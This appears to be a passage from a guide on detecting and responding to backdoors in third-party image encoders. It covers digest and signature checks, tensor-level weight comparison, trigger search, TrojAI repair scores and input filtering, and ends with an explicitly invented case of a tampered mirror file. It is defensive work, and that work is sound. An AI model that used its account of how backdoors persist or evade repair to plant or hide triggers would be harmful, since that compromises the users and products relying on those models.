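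One TrojAI team suggests screening models with weight analysis and confirming suspicious cases with a trigger search. This saves computing time but misses any backdoor that the weight analysis doesn't flag. For a single encoder intended for an important product, the inspector may as well run both tests.

### After a failed check

The right response depends on which check failed. If the digest doesn't match, the inspector should download the file again from the developer's repository and verify its digest and signature. This usually takes little effort, and it replaces the suspect weights whether or not they contain a backdoor. If the new copy matches, the user can continue the project with it.

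If a file with the correct digest appears to have a backdoor, downloading it again will give the same weights, so the user needs a different encoder, or an earlier release if the problem is new. Rejecting the model is also sensible when the supplier can't explain a difference, even if no test has found a trigger, because the supplier hasn't shown that the file matches its label.

An inspector who finds strong evidence of tampering should keep the file instead of deleting it, and store it where nobody will load it by accident, along with its digest, the download address and date, and the test results. The developer and the hosting service can then check whether other people received the same file. A report should describe what the inspector measured without accusing anyone, because the uploader may have passed on someone else's edit.

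#### Why repair is a last resort

Repair makes sense mainly when no trustworthy replacement exists. TrojAI scored repairs of backdoored models with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair that reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 76% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

On street-sign classifiers, pruning weights had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 24% of the time. A learned add-on that corrects the classifier's internal values as it runs had a much better fidelity, listed as 0.97 in the report's table and 0.94 in its text. Results on large language models were worse. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut that rate to about 41%, but the models' average score on a four-choice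 knowledge test fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. A defender can confirm that a known trigger has stopped working, but the model may respond to another that nobody has found.

CLIP-Inspector reports better results for its repair. Jindal and colleagues added each recovered trigger to correctly labelled pictures and continued training the extra network on them. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%, and accuracy stayed at about 81%. But a 6% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many pictures. The main experiments also repaired the extra network, not an encoder.

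Users can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the inputs. They can reject images that BackdoorIDS flags or paint over suspicious regions, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) propose in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. The backdoor stays in the model, so an input that the filter misses can still trigger it.

### A worked case

This case and its numbers are invented. A recycling company sorts photographs of waste with a classifier built on a frozen image encoder. The encoder has 300 million parameters and came from a third-party mirror, where it was listed as a 16-bit conversion of the published model. After it has been in use for a month, a new engineer asks whether anyone checked it.

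| Step | What the engineer finds | Result that would have changed the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the mirror's files with the developer's digests | The configuration and preprocessing files match, but the weight file doesn't | If every file had matched, this would be the published model, and only doubts about the developer would justify more tests |
| 2. Fetch the developer's own copy and verify its digest and signature | Both are correct, so the company has a trusted copy | If the developer had withdrawn the model, the company would need another encoder |
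| 3. Load the mirror's tensors into the official code | All 390 names and shapes match, and the weights have 16 bits as described | An extra tensor would have raised the question of what code the file was made for |
| 4. Round the trusted copy to 16 bits and hash each tensor | 388 tensors match | If all 390 had matched, the file would be an honest conversion and the inspection would be over |
| 5. Subtract the rounded copy from the two remaining tensors | About 2,100 entries differ, all in one late block, and one singular value in each difference is far above the rest | Small changes in nearly every tensor would have suggested fine-tuning, and the engineer would have compared them with clean fine-tunes |
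| 6. Search both encoders for triggers on an isolated machine | A pattern covering 3% of the picture controls the mirror's encoder, while the trusted copy needs 24% | An equally small pattern in both would have pointed to a weakness in the published model, so replacing the file wouldn't help |

A company that had just downloaded the file could have stopped after step 2 and used the developer's copy. This company continued because it had relied on the mirror's encoder for a month. If the search in step 6 had found no small pattern in either encoder, the edit would still be unexplained and the company would still reject the file, but it would have much less reason to report a backdoor.

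The base rate for random downloads is no longer a sensible starting point after these results. The mirror's file was supposed to be a conversion, but rounding doesn't explain changes confined to two tensors. The search then found a trigger that works on the mirror's encoder but not on the trusted copy. The engineer quarantines the file and sends the evidence to the mirror's operator and the developer. The company has the published weights, so it doesn't try to repair the file.

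The company then retrains its waste classifier on the trusted encoder, because the old classifier learned from the altered encoder's features. It runs the month's 40,000 photographs through the new system, and the answers differ from the old ones for 212 of them. Most of these are probably borderline cases, but a person checks them all for a mark like the recovered pattern. If several share one, somebody may already have used the backdoor, and the company needs to find out who supplied those photographs.
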